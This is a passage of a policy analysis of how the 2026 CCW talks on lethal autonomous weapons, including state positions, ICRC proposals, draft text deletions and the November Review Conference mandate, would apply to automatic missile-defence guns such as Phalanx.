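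Even a gun that fires only at missiles can support an attack. For example, a fleet might shell a coastal city in a war of aggression and use such guns to shoot down the missiles that the city's defenders fire back. Each interception is defensive and kills nobody, but it lets the shelling continue. The admiral cannot convincingly justify the interceptions by appealing to a duty to protect the sailors, because the best way to protect them is to stop the attack and withdraw.

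The wrong is in the war, so the fleet's automatic interception is no worse than if a sailor approved each shot. The good a defensive weapon does therefore depends on what it defends. A battery protecting a city under bombardment has a much stronger claim to an exception than an identical battery protecting the guns that bombard it.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Campaigners want states to write the distinction between people and objects into law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in the Geneva talks asked early in 2026 for an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By August, Stop Killer Robots was complaining in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that states had not addressed the issue. The ICRC (2026) had wanted the CCW's review conference to produce a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the conference ended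 in November without one.

*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, calls for states to return urgently to the idea of a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The blog does not necessarily represent the ICRC's views. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC itself supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limits on others.

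A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect most interceptors. Armies use C-RAM and Iron Dome against uncrewed threats such as rockets, shells and drones, so neither targets people on any ordinary reading. The difficult cases are weapons that can also fire at crewed boats or aircraft. If "targeting people" means that the sensors are set to detect human bodies, a Phalanx could still fire automatically at a crewed boat, and an army could avoid the ban by programming its weapons to detect vehicles. If the phrase also covers objects that normally carry people, automatic fire at boats and aircraft would be illegal. Navies would object, since boats full of explosives may attack in groups and it can be hard to see whether anyone is on board.

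Drafters could apply the ban to modes of fire instead of whole weapons. A ship could then use automatic mode against missiles but would need a person's approval to fire at a boat or an aircraft. Aegis commanders can already set different rules for different kinds of threat, so this is technically realistic. Outsiders would still find it hard to check which setting a ship was using.

Brehm supports an anti-personnel ban but warns against treating everything outside it as harmless. She thinks many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, although using those weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined. Those circumstances need to be defined because counter-drone guns, for example, would be entirely outside a ban on targeting people, yet are probably the interceptors most likely to hit someone on the ground.

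## What states and the Red Cross want the rules to say

Governments have discussed human control of weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but they seldom bring up missile defence. Singapore did in early September 2026, in the last week of the GGE's work. One proposed amendment would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of an autonomous weapon. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, and said such control would contradict the idea of autonomy and be unworkable in practice. When an air defence system faces threats only seconds away, the delegate said, a person is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully".

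Singapore is right about the fastest attacks, but the amendment covered the whole operation of a weapon, not just each shot. A ship may leave its Phalanx in automatic mode for six hours and fire it for ten seconds. For nearly all of that time the crew can switch it off, for example if a controller radios that an airliner is approaching. The amendment could therefore have meant that a ship needs a working off switch and someone free to use it. A crew can meet that requirement even if it cannot veto a particular burst.

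Most delegations accept that people must exercise some judgement over these weapons, but they disagree about when, and about whether each government may decide that for its own forces.

### Leaving control to each government

ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Turkey also opposes a treaty, but the three governments disagree about human control.

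A week after the GGE adopted its report, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" (United Nations transcript). Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons have big advantages.

Under the Russian approach, one navy could keep a sailor at the Phalanx console and another could rely only on the gun's limits on target speed. Neither would have to justify its choice to anyone else unless something went wrong. Outsiders usually cannot tell which mode a ship is using, so a government that sets its own standard and checks its own compliance faces very little constraint.

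Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the United States' argument that IHL does not require human control. Britain acknowledged this but said human control is essential to ensure compliance. Both can be right, because a crew needs some control over its gun to meet the existing duty to suspend an unlawful attack.

The United States seems to object to an international standard more than to supervision. The Pentagon's directive already has a category for operator-supervised weapons and requires realistic tests and operator training for them.

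Turkey joined the consensus on the GGE's report but first put its own reading on record. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the passages on control and human judgement do not oblige a state to keep "constant direct human control" over a weapon while it is in use. Turkey also read a sub-paragraph on mission parameters as permitting "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It gave self-protection and navigation as examples.

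The term "self-protection" clearly covers a ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile, but it also covers a combat drone that shoots back at whoever fires on it, even a man with a rifle. Turkey also set no limit on how long before the engagement a person may give the authorisation. A narrower reservation, confined to uncrewed munitions in flight, would have protected ships' guns equally well.

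Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Its delegate added that the word "must" in the report binds each state only to commitments it already has.

### Israel, India, China and South Korea

Israel, which depends on interceptors more than almost any other country, objected to the phrase "human judgement and control" because some readers might take it to mean ongoing human control while the system runs. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, "without implying continuous human supervision" (United Nations transcript).

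That accurately describes Trophy, the vehicle protection system, whose crew can do little more than switch it on. It describes Iron Dome less well, because Iron Dome's operators sometimes have time to look at a track and decide. Israel's wording would allow them to use that time but would not require them to.

India's known objections concern other parts of the text. The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that India, Russia and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear.

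China concentrated on the definition. Its delegate pointed out that since the First World War armies have had weapons that a target sets off, so the operator cannot know in advance when they will fire (United Nations transcript). China therefore opposed making the moment of engagement a condition for excluding a weapon from the definition, and said India had expressed the same idea. A Phalanx in automatic mode is similar to those older weapons in that its crew doesn't know when a missile will come. But the crew can still switch off the gun, unlike a soldier who has laid a mine and left.

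A day before the end, South Korea was ready to accept the chair's draft as it stood, and its delegate told the room that they were "actually there" (United Nations transcript). Several important provisions were removed after that. Following the adoption, China said it supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

### Rules without insisting on a treaty

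Britain has given the most developed account of how control might work without a person deciding each shot. In its view, IHL requires people to judge an attack's expected effects, and armed forces carry out that judgement through "measures of control" on both people and equipment. The British delegate warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could obscure the rest (United Nations transcript).

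For a Phalanx, the measures would include speed limits, no-fire sectors, the crew's training and the captain's orders, as well as the sailor at the console. The accident record gives Britain's position some support. A blocked sector would have helped when Jarrett's gun hit Missouri in 1991, but closer attention from the supervisor probably would not have.

But the British approach makes it easier to excuse a weak veto. If control is spread across design, training, orders and supervision, officials can nearly always point to a measure that worked. A common rule would need to require an assessment of whether the measures were good enough together, and preferably of what each one contributed.

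Canada took a similar position, saying that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the context. Its delegate did not regard the listed measures as existing obligations or as ones that all had to be applied together, so a state could choose those that suited its circumstances.

France and Germany mainly wanted an agreed text. France reminded delegates that the draft was a collection of elements for a possible instrument, not a treaty, and said it could live with the text. Germany promised "utmost flexibility" during the drafting. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) later called the agreement a positive signal at a time of growing polarisation, but Italy had wanted more in it. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the Italian delegation defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements.

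### The case for a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Austria's argument directly opposes Russia's. Its delegate said that humans must always remain in control and that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law (United Nations transcript). Austria believed that another round of discussion would resolve nothing without a mandate to negotiate.

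Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon causes a war crime or another violation of IHL. The argument is more persuasive when applied to the commander who chose the settings than to a supervisor with only seconds to react.

Bangladesh, which supported starting treaty negotiations immediately, worried about what "indirect" control might come to mean. Its delegate said that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", and that people should consider the expected effects and circumstances of the attack as well as making a general legal assessment.

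Bangladesh's test, applied to interceptors, would distinguish between ways of using the same gun. A captain who sees a raid on the radar, checks for civilian flights and switches to automatic has considered the circumstances of that attack, while a commander who signs one order allowing automatic fire for a month has not. The test would make some current practice harder to defend, but a navy could meet it without giving up automatic interception.

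### The Red Cross's two proposals

The ICRC has called for a treaty, but its reading of existing law is not far from the British and American one. It told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. Controlling the effects means being able to "anticipate, direct and limit" them (United Nations transcript). On this reading, a veto, a small range and a cleared airspace are all ways to limit the effects.

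The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than existing law. Its August 2026 working paper proposes wording for two provisions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

The first proposal would not affect a gun that fires at missiles. It probably would not stop a Phalanx from firing automatically at a crewed missile boat either, because the working paper lists tanks and warships among the objects that are military by nature.

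Read strictly, the ICRC's wording of the second proposal would forbid automatic fire at a speedboat that militants have packed with explosives, or at a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade, because both were built for civilians and became military objectives through their use. Yet armies now buy guns specifically to stop such drones.

This would barely hinder a defender facing a single boat or drone. If a ship first sees a boat 5 km away, approaching at 20 metres per second, the boat takes nearly three minutes to come within 1.5 km, so a person can easily approve the shot. Against a swarm of drones, the crew might have to approve fire at the whole group.

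The ICRC's reason for the restriction is also weaker here. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes, but a drone flying at a base with a grenade attached will not become harmless on the way. A state could argue that attaching the grenade makes the drone a weapon by nature, but the drafters would do better to settle the point in the text, for example by including uncrewed craft that carry munitions. The machine would still have to recognise the munition, and a radar return does not show what a quadcopter is carrying.

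### The campaigners and the question of timing

The campaign groups would go further on supervision. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the GGE that for control to be meaningful, people should exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before". It reasoned that the user must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in an environment that may change quickly. It was also unconvinced that autonomous weapons would be safe away from populated areas.

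How this affects a ship's gun depends on what "the time of attack" means. Almost no automatic interception could comply if it means the seconds in which the gun fires, but many could if it includes a captain's decision as the raid approaches. Human Rights Watch's reasoning supports the second reading at sea, where civilian air traffic is the main thing that changes. Beside a town, the decision would need to be renewed more often.

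Stop Killer Robots makes the same connection as Panama. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, the campaign argued that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. It welcomed draft measures to help users understand how their systems work. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people would not cover missile-defence guns, but its demand for meaningful control over all weapon systems would require crews to understand the gun and keep meaningful control over where and when it fires.

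### The draft applied to a Phalanx

The GGE worked through a series of drafts called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures states should take to ensure it. The table applies these measures to a Phalanx in automatic mode and shows what had happened to them by the adoption in September 2026.

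| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Phalanx in automatic mode | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Met if the captain decides when to switch the gun on and knows its limits | Delegates removed the reference to ethical considerations |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Range limits the area; speed settings limit the targets, but loosely; the crew has to limit the duration | Delegates removed the number of engagements |
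| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | Met, because only the crew changes the settings | Accounts conflict |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Met by an off switch, depending on what "timely" means | Probably survived |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Met in open sea; doubtful where airliners fly nearby | The restriction to military objects had gone by July 2026 |

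A captain could satisfy nearly all of these measures with existing equipment and sensible orders. The ICRC would expect this, since it told delegates that the measures reflect how armed forces already use weapons, "including existing autonomous weapons". It also observed that the measures set no maximum area or time.

The word "timely" is the weakest part of the draft's deactivation requirement. A switch that stops the gun in one second is timely if the crew has a minute before the first round, but it cannot prevent a mistaken shot by a vehicle protection system that reacts in a third of a second. The draft does not specify whether deactivation must be possible before the first engagement or only before the next one. Even the weaker requirement would be valuable, because it would let a supervisor stop a series of mistakes.

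The December draft also does not require anyone to watch the weapon while it runs. The ICRC pointed out that two of the measures, as then worded, required users to be able to take the listed actions but not necessarily to take them. A Phalanx that could be switched off could therefore comply with the deactivation clause even if nobody was watching it. A state that left it unattended might still violate the duty to take constant care, but that duty comes from existing law. If negotiators want the rules to require human supervision, they will have to include that requirement in the text.

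Removing the limit on the number of engagements matters less for this gun than for others, because its magazine holds only about 21 seconds of fire. With two-second bursts, the gun would be empty after ten engagements, and people would have to reload it. A laser that runs on the ship's electricity has no such limit.

The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted the limit on the number of engagements restored. The ICRC thought it gave useful and concrete guidance about the scale of an operation. But a fixed maximum could be dangerous in a saturation attack. If six missiles arrived and a gun had to stop after four engagements, the last two might hit the ship. Allowing a supervisor to lift the limit at once would largely solve this problem, and the pause would give the crew a chance to notice if the first four targets had not been missiles.

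Delegates never fully agreed on whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC, citing Egypt, said that every measure was necessary, even if the details varied. Canada disagreed, and Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. If states may choose from the list, a navy could cite its chain of command and ignore how long the gun stays on.

### What the final report kept and lost

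In den Bosch summarised the adopted text for the preparatory meeting. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them and the relevant measures (United Nations transcript).

The word order was one of the most disputed points. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", but the final version has "control and human judgement". Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece accepted the new order because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Britain preferred it because it considers human mechanisms only part of the controls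 a force needs.

Pakistan had distinguished human judgement from human control in 2025, as Hankyoreh 21 recounts. Human judgement means deciding the legal questions, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Human control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. By these definitions, a sailor who recognises an airliner but cannot stop the gun in time has judgement without control. Under the new word order, a government could argue that the gun's own speed limits provide the control, as long as a person made the judgement earlier.

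The most important deletion was the December draft's ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC had called the ban essential. Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. According to Hankyoreh 21, its delegation argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the provision redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

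The draft required only what IHL already requires, which does not include perfect foresight, though Israel had a fair point about surprises in battle. If the American and Austrian delegations were both right that the provision added nothing to the law, removing it did not change the law. The loss is practical, because the provision would have made an officer placing a gun beside a town ask whether anyone could say where its rounds and debris might land. The general duty to obey IHL includes that question only implicitly, so the officer could overlook it.

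Hankyoreh 21 lists several other deletions. One provision would have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Another would have required them to review changes that affect how existing systems identify, select and engage targets. This was relevant to guns already in service, because a software update can change what they fire at. The final text still covers legal reviews, which Turkey said it would conduct according to its own obligations.

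The magazine also reports that delegates removed a ban on materially changing a system's targets or mission parameters without a person's approval. But hours before the adoption, Turkey was still giving its interpretation of a sub-paragraph on mission parameters, so either delegates removed the provision that night or a weaker version survived. The difference is small for a gun with fixed settings but could be considerable for one that learns in the field, since such a ban would prevent the software from adding light aircraft to its list of targets without approval.

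Timely deactivation probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to keep it and did not list it among the losses in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). There, Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, and objects that the final version refers only to IHL and no longer to international law generally. In den Bosch's phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" may be somewhat wider than IHL. Human rights law matters most for counter-drone guns that protect airports in peacetime, and neither phrase obviously covers that use.

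### Accountability

The accountability provisions start from the undisputed principle that states and individuals remain responsible because people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would require states to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate IHL.

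Other parts of the draft address problems that contributed to real accidents. Under these provisions, states should provide understandable displays, train people in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. Better training and clearer displays might have helped both the Patriot crews of 2003, who had been taught to trust their system, and the crew of Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification equipment had failed. But none of these measures specifies how much warning a supervisor needs, so an army could follow them all and still approve a gun that gives its operator four seconds of warning.

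During the last week, In den Bosch shortened one of the accountability paragraphs. He told delegates that it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters" (United Nations transcript). The final report also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability.

Turkey argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable systems. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions in response to the complaint that the terms were vague. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

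Traceability is probably the most serious of these losses for missile defence. Investigators could show that Iran Air 655 had been climbing only because they had Aegis's recording of its flight. Without such records, an inquiry into a mistaken interception has to rely on frightened people's memories of a few seconds. Navies can keep the data anyway, and many surely do, but a common rule would have made it harder for a government to say that none existed. The head of the South Korean peace group Peace MOMO, who watched the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletion weakened the basis for tracing the cause of an accident.

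### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Support for negotiations had grown quickly by then. In September 2025, Brazil had spoken for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its 128 members. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so not all of the increase represents firm commitments.

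The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that most others support. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

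The conference compromised by giving the GGE a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on anti-personnel systems.

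The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote. In 2026, 163 states there voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The committee's 2025 resolution had called on CCW members to complete the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Voting for such a resolution is a weaker commitment than promising to join a treaty, and it doesn't show what a government thinks about supervised guns. But the 163 votes suggest that a proposal to start negotiations outside the CCW would pass. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

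Whether states choose a treaty or a voluntary framework will affect how precisely they have to deal with missile defence. Under a voluntary framework, Turkey could keep its broad reading of self-protection while Austria still held that humans must always remain in control. Treaty negotiators would have more reason to decide whether a gun may fire by itself at a missile, a drone or a boat, and for how long. But the countries that rely most on interceptors might not join a treaty that precise. The United States and Israel have stayed outside Additional Protocol I for almost fifty years, and they could stay outside a new treaty too.
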